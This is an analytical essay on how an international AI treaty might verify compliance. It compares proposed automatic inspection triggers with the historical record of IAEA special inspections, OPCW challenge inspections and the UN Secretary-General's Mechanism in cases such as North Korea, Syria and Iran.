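The vote matters only if someone asks for one, and governments may prefer not to accuse a powerful country. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari address this problem in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal published by Uppsala University that grew out of a two-day research event in April 2026. They argue that states don't use formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator, so verification should not depend on a state's willingness to accuse another.

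They propose a new organisation with three layers:

- A monitoring network would run all the time, collecting data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of AI models through cloud services, along with whatever measurements operators volunteer.
- On-site inspections would back it up. Something odd in the data, a request from a member state or the regular schedule for the largest facilities could each prompt a visit.
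- Automatic triggers would start a challenge inspection when the pattern of computing looked abnormal, without anyone having to make an accusation.

The MIRI draft also doesn't require an accuser, since the technical body's analysts can raise a case, but it still requires the vote. The Uppsala triggers would presumably bypass the vote too, because otherwise a violator's powerful ally would use it to block the inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not say this explicitly. They also leave calibrating the triggers, which is most of the difficulty, to later work.

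**Who would set the thresholds that trigger inspections?** If all member states had to agree on each threshold, a single government could still hold out for a weak one. Even so, this would be an improvement, because states would vote on a general rule before knowing whom it would catch. A cheating state could stay just below a published threshold. Secret thresholds would be harder to evade, but few governments would agree to admit inspectors based on a formula they had never seen.

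The thresholds would also go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change in cycles of 6 to 24 months and inspection procedures to need continuous revision. A trigger written into a treaty could be useless before every country had ratified it. Someone at the agency would need the authority to adjust it, perhaps for a limited period, as in the MIRI draft.

Most of the data would come from the accused state. Its utilities know how much power each site draws, its cloud companies see how customers use their models, and it can stop volunteering measurements at any time. Export records don't cover chips that a country makes for itself. The agency would therefore need a rule that missing data counts as abnormal.

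Harack and colleagues suggest this sort of trigger for a narrower purpose. They imagine small data centres in shipping containers, which a military could move around without revealing their location. Inspectors would check the hardware first, and the container would then send a continuous signal to show that nobody had tampered with it. If the signal stopped for longer than an agreed number of seconds, the owner would have to bring the container back for another inspection. This looks more workable than a general search for anomalies, because both sides can see that a signal has stopped and nobody has to interpret a graph. The containers are highly speculative, as Harack and colleagues say.

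False alarms would burden inspectors far too much unless they were extremely rare. Kimpson and colleagues' power meter has a 1% false alarm rate. With 288 five-minute periods in a day, inspectors would be called to one honest data centre about three times a day.

Judging longer periods would help, but even a low error rate could produce many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the agency checks 1,000 sites once a day, or 365,000 checks a year. With one false alarm in every thousand checks, it would get 365 false alarms a year. If there was also one real violation and the system caught it, inspectors would have 366 alarms to investigate, only one of them real. To keep false alarms down to 20 a year worldwide, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 18,000 checks.

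Each visit prompted by a false alarm takes up a team's time, gives foreigners another look at a company's secrets, and makes the next alarm easier to ignore. A state with something to hide might deliberately set off alarms at harmless sites to keep inspectors busy. The agency could make the triggers less sensitive, but then it would miss more real violations.

It would be cheaper for an alarm to trigger a query to the state instead of a visit. The state would have a day or two to explain the reading, the agency would compare the answer with satellite images and chip records, and inspectors would travel only if the answer did not match that evidence. This would be slower, but the query could include an automatic order to preserve the logs.

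There is no direct evidence on whether states would accept automatic inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues set aside the question of whether the United States and China would sign such a treaty. The American government has rejected a global regulator, and it would probably like a system that sends inspectors without asking its permission even less than a council on which it has a veto. But an automatic inspection involves no accusation, and a government might find it easier to admit inspectors because a meter reading crossed a threshold than because a rival accused it of cheating.

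Automatic triggers would let an investigation start without an accuser, and perhaps without a vote, but the accused state would still decide whether to let inspectors in. The triggers would also do little to detect banned research by a few people on ordinary computers, or an incident that a government concealed, because neither would necessarily show up as unusual computing. A member state or a whistleblower would still have to report those cases.

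### When the measurements do not settle it

When two states disagree about the same technical evidence, Harack and colleagues prefer automated checks, which can test the accused state's data without showing it to the other side. If automated checks can't resolve the accuser's question, they would call in human assessors.

The two states would set up a data centre in a neutral location and verify its hardware, staff and security together. The accused state would decide which parts of its data the assessors could see. For each question, the assessors would then report a single bit, yes or no, on whether the data complied with the agreement. Harack and colleagues leave open how to transmit the answer, but mention flags that observers could read from well outside the building.

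The assessors might then be barred from working for any government or major AI company for some years. In an extreme case, they might also have to live and work in isolation, possibly for years. The authors consider isolation unworkable in most situations but would keep it as an option for a dispute that threatened to end an important agreement.

The method protects secrets very well, but a bare "no" combines the fact-finding with the ruling. Other governments would learn that the assessors had found a breach, but not what it was or how serious, and the accused state could reply that the assessors had misunderstood a file. The accused state would also have a veto over what the assessors saw. The assessors could examine only the data they were given, so they could never find an undeclared data centre. No suitable building exists yet. Harack and colleagues think that construction could start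 immediately, but they know of no public, robust solution to some of the security problems.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, asks which parts of a nuclear-style agency could work for AI, without taking a side on whether the world needs one. The three tools she discusses at length are for gathering information rather than settling disputes. She rates an obligatory inventory of data-centre hardware as hardly feasible for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. She rates voluntary reporting by AI companies somewhat higher. She is most hopeful about a public database of news reports, company announcements, research papers and shipping records, sorted by country and company. Independent researchers could build it without any government's permission.

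A database like that would let an investigator start with a file on the accused country, but it could never prove a violation. Krawec attributes the strength of the nuclear system to this kind of cross-checking, in which analysts compare a state's declarations with inspectors' measurements and open-source reports.

Scher and colleagues do not expect an agency soon either. They say the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, and they sketch a six-stage path towards it in which the full institution arrives only at the fourth stage. Secure communication channels between American and Chinese officials come at the second, which is roughly where the September 2026 announcement would fit. The two governments could adopt the deadlines for answering a complaint before the rest, by requiring an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days on their planned incident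 channel. They would not need to create an organisation or admit inspectors to do this.

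## What do the nuclear and chemical agencies show about investigating members?

Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could stop an inspection of itself with a single vote. No member has that power at the IAEA or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which have both investigated their own members for decades. Accused states have still kept inspectors out, and no government appears to have ever used the most powerful procedure in the chemical weapons treaty.

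### Special inspections at the IAEA

Most IAEA inspections are routine checks that declared nuclear material is where it should be. A special inspection adds visits to the routine schedule, or gives inspectors access to places and records that routine inspections do not cover. The agency can request one itself, so no other state has to make an accusation.

The power comes from the safeguards agreement that each state signs with the agency. Hans Blix, then the director general, quoted the relevant articles of North Korea's agreement in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). They work in four steps:

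1. The agency concludes that the information it has from the state is not enough for it to do its job.
2. The two sides consult at once. At this stage the agency can visit extra locations only if the state agrees.
3. If the state refuses, the director general can go to the Board of Governors, the agency's 35-member executive council. The Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay.
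4. If the state still refuses, the Board can find that the agency is unable to verify that no nuclear material has gone into weapons, and report this to the UN Security Council.

The Board normally decides by simple majority, so an accused state would need many allies to win a vote. But that state can still refuse to let inspectors in, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions. The best-known special inspection that went ahead was in Romania in 1992, at the government's own request.

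### How North Korea refused

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The following month it declared its nuclear material, including some plutonium. It said its engineers had extracted all of the plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single round of reprocessing in 1990.

Inspectors took samples of North Korea's plutonium and of the waste from producing it. The composition of used fuel depends on how long it spent in the reactor, so both samples should have matched the fuel's declared history. By July 1992 the inspectors knew that the samples matched neither that history nor each other. North Korea might have made more plutonium than it had declared, and the agency could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

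The agency suspected that two nearby sites held nuclear waste that would settle the question. In September 1992 its officials briefly visited one of them, a building under military control that seemed to have only one storey. Later information suggested that it also had an underground level, which they had not seen. North Korea then refused further visits, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on third-party information.

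Blix formally requested access to both sites on 9 February 1993. The Board backed him on 25 February and gave North Korea a month. On 10 March the North Koreans replied that a joint American and South Korean military exercise had put the country in a "state of semi-war", and two days later they announced they were leaving the NPT. Withdrawal takes three months, so the safeguards agreement still applied, but this made no practical difference. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

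The agency took 51 days to go from request to referral, and nobody had entered the building. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply and asked Blix to keep talking, according to his letter in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The complaint about third-party information would come up in an AI case too. The IAEA had a good answer because its own samples had given it reason for doubt before anyone looked at the two buildings. An AI agency could not give that answer if it relied entirely on American satellite pictures to accuse China, or on a Chinese intelligence report to accuse the United States. The agency's own meters and chip counts at declared data centres would therefore be useful even in a dispute about an undeclared one.

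### Syria and Iran

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Deir el-Zour, in eastern Syria. Syria had levelled the site by the time IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008. The inspectors took samples that contained particles of processed uranium. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli bombs, but the agency thought this unlikely. Syria refused to allow a second visit or to open three other places the agency asked to see.

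The agency never requested a special inspection. It worked from the samples, satellite images and information from other governments, and in May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. In June the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, which took no action.

After Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. They found buried parts of the reactor and, at an undeclared site, 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear activities* (2026). The Board closed the case on 9 September 2026, 19 years after the bombing. The 2011 finding had been right, which suggests that investigators can reach sound conclusions even when they have to work mostly from outside.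 But the uranium and the buried structures were still there when inspectors got in, whereas the logs of an AI training run would probably be gone after such a long delay.

On the same day, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance 15 months earlier, on 12 June 2025, because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after that finding, and the United States soon joined in.

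By the end of that month, the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. By mid-November 2026 they had been able to revisit only one Iranian facility, the Bushehr power plant, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency has therefore lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. It says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material.

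Russia and China could not keep the referral off the Security Council's agenda, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. They lost by 11 votes to 2, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, but they can still veto any sanctions that follow.

In both countries, the bombing made it harder to establish the facts. Syria cleared away the ruins, and Iran blames the situation on the attacks. The MIRI draft would let members strike AI hardware if they had credible evidence of a forbidden project. A member that struck before inspectors had seen the site would destroy some of the evidence and give the accused state a plausible reason to keep inspectors out afterwards.

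### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Any of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The US government publishes the rules online in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and the timetable in the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

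The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council at the same time. It has to name the site, the rule it thinks the other state has broken, and the evidence. The director-general chooses the team from a standing list of inspectors, and the team can't include citizens of either state.

| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Within 1 hour of the request | The director-general acknowledges it |
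| Within 12 hours of the request | The Executive Council can stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The director-general tells the accused state which site the team will visit |
| Hour 0 | The team arrives in the country |
| Hour 12 | The accused state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Hour 24 | The accused state accepts the boundary that the accuser drew around the site, or proposes another |
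| Hour 36 | The team reaches the boundary and starts watching the exits itself |
| Hour 108 | The accused state lets the team in |
| 84 hours after entry | The inspection ends, unless the accused state agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after the team gets home | The team submits a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The accused state sees a draft and can ask the agency to withhold secrets |
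| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits its final report |

These are the latest times allowed, and a cooperative state could open the site much sooner. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, write that an inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, but 12 hours is only the minimum warning before the team lands. A state that used all the time allowed could keep the team outside an undeclared site for five days (12 + 108 hours). At most declared chemical sites the limit is about 39 hours, because there is little to negotiate about the boundary.

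In five days, 10,000 H100s could complete, one after another, four training runs that the MIRI draft forbids. The rules on exits would not help much either, because the team can inspect vans and lorries as they leave but not people or their private cars. An engineer could walk out with the model weights on a storage drive. The accused state can also log off its computers to protect secrets. That is reasonable in a chemical plant, but in a data centre it would hide most of the evidence. An AI agency would have to write its own on-site rules.

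### Who can stop it

The voting rule would be much easier to copy. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all the Council's members vote against it within 12 hours. They are supposed to do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

The Council has 41 seats, so 31 members would have to vote against an inspection to block it. If the accuser and the accused both had seats, 39 members could vote, and any nine of them could let the inspection go ahead by abstaining or not attending. An accused state would have to persuade 31 governments to instruct their ambassadors to vote against the inspection within 12 hours.

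If the MIRI draft adopted the OPCW's rule while its Council consisted only of the United States and China, neither could vote in a dispute between them, so nobody could stop the inspection. Drafters who wanted some protection against frivolous requests would have to add other members to the Council. Under the OPCW's rule, unlike the draft's, a larger Council would not make inspections easier to block.

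A ruling is harder to obtain than an inspection. The inspection team reports only facts, including how far the accused state cooperated, and the Council then considers whether anyone has broken the convention. Such decisions generally need two-thirds of the Council's members, or 28 votes, so 14 members that reliably side with the accused state could prevent a formal finding, though every member would still receive the inspectors' report.

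### Why no one seems to have asked for one

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, called the challenge inspection the most significant part of the convention. The convention took effect in April 1997, and there is no public record of any member requesting a challenge inspection since.

Members have repeatedly accused each other of breaking the convention. Cuba has accused the United States of violating it at the Guantánamo Bay base, and the United States has accused Iran of failing to declare all of its chemical weapons activities. In October 2021, 45 members sent Russia formal questions about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia answered within days with questions of its own. The accusers were not satisfied, but none took the next step.

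One explanation is that members can settle their doubts more quietly. A member that receives a request for clarification has ten days to answer it, and the accuser can then ask the Council to press for a fuller answer. If such requests settled most cases, challenge inspections might be rare because the threat of one was enough to get answers. That is hard to test, because there would be no inspections whether the procedure was a perfect deterrent or useless. The explanation also fits the known cases badly, because the accusers kept complaining in public.

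The risks to the accuser seem a better explanation. The accuser has to hand over its evidence, which may show the accused how its spies work. The inspectors may arrive after the accused has cleaned up, and if they find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared. The Council then has to consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay some of the costs. The accused can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites.

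In some disputes, a site inspection would not have answered the question. A visit to a Russian laboratory might have shown that someone there had made a nerve agent, but probably not who had poisoned Navalny. This limitation doesn't apply to accusations about hidden stockpiles or factories, which challenge inspections are meant to investigate.

Most of these risks would be greater for AI. A state can delete logs faster than it can clean a chemical plant, so an inspection would be more likely to leave the accuser without evidence. Governments might also fear that a rival would retaliate by demanding an inspection of their most valuable companies. An AI agency should be able to start an investigation itself, as the IAEA can, because its members may never dare to request one.

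### Naming the attackers in Syria

During the Syrian civil war, the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission that could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint investigation with the United Nations named culprits until 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal.

Britain and other members then bypassed the Security Council by calling a special session of all the convention's members, who decided on 27 June 2018 that the OPCW should identify the perpetrators itself. The vote was 82 to 24, above the required two-thirds of votes cast. Russia and China voted against, but neither has a veto at the OPCW.

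The Investigation and Identification Team published four reports between 2020 and 2024. It reports only whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone was responsible, and it is not a court.

| Report | Attack | Who the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Three attacks on Ltamenah, March 2017 | The Syrian air force, which dropped sarin twice and chlorine once |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | The Syrian air force, which dropped chlorine from a helicopter |
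| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | The Syrian air force, which dropped two chlorine cylinders that killed 43 people |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Islamic State, which fired shells filled with mustard agent |

Assad's government refused to cooperate with the team or let it into the country, so the investigators relied on samples from earlier missions, interviews with witnesses, fragments of the weapons and satellite images. They also checked impurities in the sarin against the OPCW's records of Syria's own production method. They could do this only because the agency had obtained those records when Syria gave up its declared stockpile.

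The work was slow. The first report came 21 months after the vote and three years after the attacks. In April 2021, nine days after the second report, the members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation, but Russia continued to protect Syria at the Security Council.

A similar team could help in a dispute over an incident where the victim holds much of the evidence, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers. Investigators could compare the agent's behaviour in the hospital's records with the behaviour of models the agency had already tested. A match would be weaker evidence of who was responsible than the impurities in sarin, because someone else might have stolen or rented the same model.

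The 2018 vote also depended on a rule that lets two-thirds of the members overrule the rest. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, members could not create such a team if the United States or China objected. An AI treaty could instead let all the members decide on new investigative powers by a two-thirds vote, but the United States and China might well refuse to sign it for that reason.

### Is an "IAEA for AI" worth having?

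Sam Altman and others have suggested the IAEA as a model for AI. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, doubts that it would be enough. He argues that the IAEA and the OPCW can inspect and report but depend on powerful states to act on their findings, so the agreements fail when a powerful state loses interest in them or protects the violator.

His first case is the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, although IAEA inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. His second case is Syria, where Russia blocked tougher measures at the Security Council. In both cases the inspectors got the facts right, but the response of other states failed. A good investigation may therefore change nothing, which is a serious limitation, but neither case shows that a different kind of investigator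 would have done better.

Wasil's Russian case is more damaging to the agency model. In May 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and Wasil notes that the OPCW opened no official investigation. Wasil and colleagues add that the organisation considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated". Russia remained a member of the OPCW but lost its place on the Executive Council, in an election held months before the American finding. Wasil describes this as the loss of Russia's seat at the OPCW and presents it as one of the consequences.

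Ukraine later asked the OPCW for technical assistance, and in November 2024 the organisation confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a tear gas that the convention bans as a weapon of war. The report did not identify who had used it. The OPCW could confirm what was in the soil because Ukraine controlled the trench and invited the experts, but no member demanded an inspection on Russian territory. An AI agency might be in a similar position with the United States and China, able to examine the victim's computers but not the suspect's data centre.

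Krawec's answer to this kind of criticism is that people tend to reject the nuclear model in general terms, without looking at what inspectors do. Her review of 24 IAEA tools is good evidence that parts of the nuclear system apply to AI. But it does not answer Wasil's main point, because even the public database she favours cannot force a great power to admit inspectors.

The history of biological weapons is a better argument for inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, ran a secret programme that employed over 50,000 people. Outsiders learned its full extent only after two senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification for this failure. In 2001 the United States rejected a verification system that other countries had proposed, partly because a violator could still hide work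 in undeclared facilities. The same objection applies to an AI agency, although a large data centre is much easier to spot from the air than a laboratory.

Wasil does not reject an agency, though he expects compliance to rise and fall with politics. He thinks an AI agreement could still succeed if it lasted long enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced systems safely. He thinks political conditions might allow them 10, 30 or 50 years, and says nobody knows exactly how long they would need. On this view, an agency might have given researchers enough time even if it lost access to a country after a decade.

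A permanent agency also has inspectors ready to deploy. The IAEA's inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field last year, at over 1,400 facilities, its director general told the Security Council. A government considering a challenge inspection can ask the OPCW beforehand whether a team is available. An AI agency would need years to build a similar capacity, and until then it might not be faster than a panel recruited for one dispute.

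If a state turns away an AI agency's inspectors, the agency's options depend on what it is allowed to conclude. The IAEA can report, even without access, that it is "not able to verify" a state's compliance. This puts pressure on the accused state without claiming that a violation has been proved. North Korea and Syria both refused access, and both were hiding something. But Iraq obstructed inspectors for years in the 1990s, and the Americans found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. Governments with nothing to hide would have even stronger reasons to keep foreigners away from their AI systems, so an agency's inability to verify compliance would be weaker evidence of guilt in an AI case.

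## How does the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism work, and what has it achieved?

Any UN member can use the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism (UNSGM) at any time to request an investigation of a suspected chemical or biological attack. The IAEA and the OPCW employ inspectors, but the Secretary-General has only a roster of people to call, kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which also looks after the mechanism. The mechanism "is not a standing investigative body", according to UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*.

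The Mechanism's permanent staff consists of one part-time official paid from the UN's regular budget and three people paid by donor governments, according to *Report of a Workshop on Preparing for Biological Weapons Investigations* (2026) from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Yet no other international body can investigate a suspected biological attack. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has handled chemical cases since 1997, except in countries that have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

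### Where the power comes from

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but provides no way to investigate a breach. The UN General Assembly began to fill the gap in 1980, when it asked the Secretary-General to look into reports of chemical attacks in Indochina and Afghanistan. The United States blamed the reported attacks on the Soviet Union and its allies. A second resolution, in 1982, covered allegations in general. The Soviet bloc voted against both resolutions (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons*, 2024).

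When Iran reported Iraqi gas attacks during their war in the 1980s, both superpowers at first opposed an investigation. The Soviet Union thought such decisions belonged to the Security Council. The United States hoped Iraq would win and was prepared to overlook the attacks. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent experts anyway, and they confirmed that Iran had been attacked with chemical weapons many times. The scale of the attacks and public pressure seem to have changed minds, and on 30 November 1987 the General Assembly adopted resolution 42/37C without a vote.

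That resolution is the mechanism's legal basis. It asks the Secretary-General to investigate when any member reports possible chemical or biological weapons use that may violate the Geneva Protocol or customary international law. The investigation is meant "to ascertain the facts of the matter", and the Secretary-General is asked to report promptly to all members. The mandate therefore covers finding facts, but not ruling on whether a state broke the law or deciding how to respond. The Security Council recognised the mechanism in resolution 620 in 1988. Six experts, including a Soviet general and an American arms control official, then wrote detailed guidelines, which the UN published in 1989 as document A/44/561. The Assembly endorsed the guidelines by consensus in 1990.

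General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so the six experts spent much of their time on how to make on-site investigations obligatory and how to get governments to commit to receiving them. They found no way to bind states, and they presented all their guidelines as recommendations.

### From request to report

*Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day rehearsal that Germany hosted in Berlin in September 2022. In the scenario, drug-resistant plague broke out among refugees in a fictional country, whose government suspected an attack by a hostile neighbour and asked the Secretary-General to investigate. A real investigation would follow the guidelines in the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989).

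The government would send whatever information it had, such as the location, the weather at the time, the number of victims, their symptoms and any test results. If this was too sparse or ambiguous, the Secretary-General would ask for clarification, which should arrive within 24 to 36 hours. The decision should come within 24 hours of the original report, so it could be due before the clarification arrived. The drafters qualified all their deadlines with some form of "if possible".

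The Secretary-General makes the decision without a vote. He or she would probably consult members of the Security Council first, as has happened before, but the permanent members have no veto. The guidelines allow only a few reasons for not sending a team to the site: the evidence remains doubtful, too much time has passed, or the team could not reach the site safely. If the problem is time or access, the Secretary-General should explain this to every UN member, so a government that kept investigators out would at least do so publicly.

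The team should leave within 48 hours of the decision. The Secretary-General picks its members from the roster, with advice from expert consultants, who are senior specialists on a separate list. Under the MIRI draft, the accuser and the accused would both have to approve the inspectors. The UN guidelines give neither side that right, although a host government could presumably block an inspector by refusing a visa.

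Meanwhile, UN officials would exchange letters with the host government about security, transport and access. The host should let the team interview anyone it needs to and let the team's equipment and samples through customs unopened. In return, the host may send an observer, provided this does not slow the work, and may have a duplicate of any sample large enough to share. Its officials should not press the experts for propaganda statements.

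The rules on samples are the most carefully thought-out part of the guidelines:

1. The team collects soil, water, blood or tissue, and takes similar samples from a place or person that the attack did not touch.
2. It prepares three sets. In each, clean samples sit among the suspect ones under code numbers, so the laboratory cannot tell which are which. A laboratory that "finds" plague in the clean ones has made a mistake.
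3. Each set also includes samples openly marked as clean, which the laboratory uses to calibrate its equipment.
4. Two laboratories start work at once. The third does so only if their results conflict or settle nothing.

Samples that never leave the team's custody carry the most weight, and someone from the team or the UN should accompany them to the laboratory.

The team then writes a report on how far the evidence supports the allegation. Team members who disagree can record their dissent. The experts and laboratories should keep their findings confidential until the Secretary-General sends the report to all UN members. The guidelines call for the report "as early as possible" but set no specific deadline, and no penalty follows from the report.

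If everyone met the deadlines, a team would leave within three days of the request. No investigation has yet tested this timeline in a biological case, and in Syria deployment took five months.

### Who would go, and who would test the samples

In July 2026 the roster held 649 qualified experts, who could join a team in the field, as well as 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism Issue 12* (2026). Far fewer people have been trained. UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2023), a presentation to diplomats in Geneva, counted 97 experts who had taken the two-week basic course, when the roster had 626. There have been four more basic courses since, and the latest, in Johannesburg in July 2026, had 16 participants. If the other three were about the same size, about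 160 people have now taken the course. That is equal to about a quarter of the current roster, though some of them have probably left it.

After the basic course, experts can take shorter ones on interviewing witnesses, working in dangerous places or shipping infectious material. UNODA's *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism Issue 11* (2026) lists one from November 2025 on managing a biological crime scene. UNODA also tests once a year whether people on the roster respond when contacted. It planned a simulation exercise in Brindisi, Italy, for the week of 30 November 2026. Donor governments pay for nearly all of this, so a budget change in Canada or Germany could reduce the number of trained investigators.

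The roster draws heavily on Western countries. In November 2024, countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group supplied 250 of the 637 qualified experts and 47 of the 92 laboratories. Latin America and the Caribbean had one laboratory. An accused government outside that group could use this imbalance to attack the findings, even if the science was sound. UNODA publishes only regional totals and keeps names and nationalities confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the people listed have the right skills.

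*Strengthening the United Nations Secretary-General’s Mechanism to an alleged use of bioweapons* (Appelt, Rohleder and colleagues, 2021) explains that, for the mechanism's first 30 years, the UN knew little about what the listed laboratories could do. In 2017, Germany started the RefBio programme, which tests the laboratories on bacteria, viruses and toxins. Denmark and Sweden have run tests on the analysis of genome data, and two Chinese institutes have organised other tests, including one in 2022 on an unknown "Disease X".

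According to Spiez Laboratory's *UNSGM Designated Laboratories Workshop Report* (2025), from the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, laboratories are very good at identifying the agent but still have trouble identifying the strain. They have particular trouble when a sample contains very little of the agent or a lot of other material. The strain matters because it might show where the agent came from, whereas finding plague bacteria, for example, shows only that plague is present. In at least some of the tests so far, the organisers also told the laboratories what to look for, which an attacker would not do.

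A laboratory must also sign a technical arrangement with the UN before it can receive a real sample. In September 2025, experts were still drafting a standard text for the arrangement. Without a standard text, lawyers could still be negotiating when the samples are ready to ship.

### The record

| Years | Alleged attacks | Who asked | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–82 | Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan | United States | Inconclusive |
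| 1984–88 | Iraqi attacks on Iran | Iran | Confirmed |
| 1992 | By rebels in Mozambique | Mozambique | Inconclusive |
| 1992 | By Armenia against Azerbaijan | Armenia | No evidence of use |
| 2013 | Syrian civil war | Syria, France, Britain and the United States | Confirmed in four of seven cases |

The first two of the five inquiries began before the 1987 resolution, although the work in Iran continued into 1988. The mechanism in its present form has started only three investigations in almost 40 years, and none of the five concerned a biological attack.

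Access explains much of the difference between the two inquiries of the 1980s. None of the governments accused in 1981 let investigators in. The experts found signs that someone might have used a toxic substance but could not be certain. Independent scientists later concluded that the "yellow rain" at the centre of the American accusation probably had a natural cause. In the other inquiry, Iran was the victim, controlled the territory and wanted the experts there.

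Armenia's case is unusual because the accused state requested the investigation. Azerbaijan said that Armenia had used chemical weapons against it, and Armenia turned to the UN to refute the charge. The team found no evidence of an attack. A falsely accused government can use the mechanism to answer a charge that it could never disprove by itself.

### Syria, 2013

On 19 March 2013, an attack killed people at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, and the Syrian government and the rebels blamed each other. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW had no authority to investigate on its own. Syria asked Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon for an investigation, and he announced one on 21 March. The Swedish scientist Åke Sellström led the team, with help from the OPCW and the World Health Organization.

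France and Britain wanted the team to investigate other alleged attacks too, in places where they suspected the government. Syria would accept only an investigation of Khan al-Asal. The dispute lasted until late July, when Syria agreed to let the team visit three sites. The team reached Damascus on 18 August, 150 days after Ban's announcement, although the guidelines allow a team 48 hours to set out. Part of the team had been waiting in Cyprus since April, so recruitment was not the main cause of the delay. Syria had requested the investigation but could still delay it for months by disputing its scope.

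Three days after the team arrived, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs on the edge of Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. The investigators were staying a few kilometres away. On 25 August the government agreed to let them in and to stop fighting for several hours a day. Snipers fired on their convoy on the first trip, but they kept going and made two more trips that week to collect samples and interview survivors. Ban presented their report to the Security Council on 16 September, 26 days after the attack. It found clear and convincing evidence that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin.

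Twenty-six days is remarkably fast for work in a war zone, but it isn't the mechanism's normal pace. The team was already in the country with its equipment, the attack was within driving distance, and the United States was threatening air strikes, which made it dangerous for Syria to refuse. The first report came 179 days after Ban's announcement in March.

The team later reported on seven alleged attacks, and both Jakob and colleagues and Brackmann and colleagues count four as confirmed.

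Sellström's team did not say who had fired the rockets. Ban had asked it to establish only whether anyone had used chemical weapons. The 1987 resolution did not require this restriction. Jakob and colleagues think the mechanism's mandate at least implicitly allows investigators to name a culprit, depending on the request and the politics of the case. Under the guidelines, a team should also report anything it learns about a weapon's origin. The most likely reason for the restriction is that Syria would not have admitted investigators who might accuse its own army. This is an inference, but it fits the five months of negotiations over which sites they could visit.

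The investigators had the best evidence but no mandate to assign blame. Their report did give the directions from which some of the rockets had come, and Human Rights Watch traced these back to a Syrian military base. Rocket specialists later objected that one type of rocket could not have flown that far. Outsiders were left to argue over who was responsible until later investigations set out to identify attackers in Syria.

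On 14 September, two days before Ban presented the findings, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, so the report does not explain Syria's decision to give them up. The threat of air strikes probably had more to do with it. But the report did make it much harder to deny that there had been a sarin attack.

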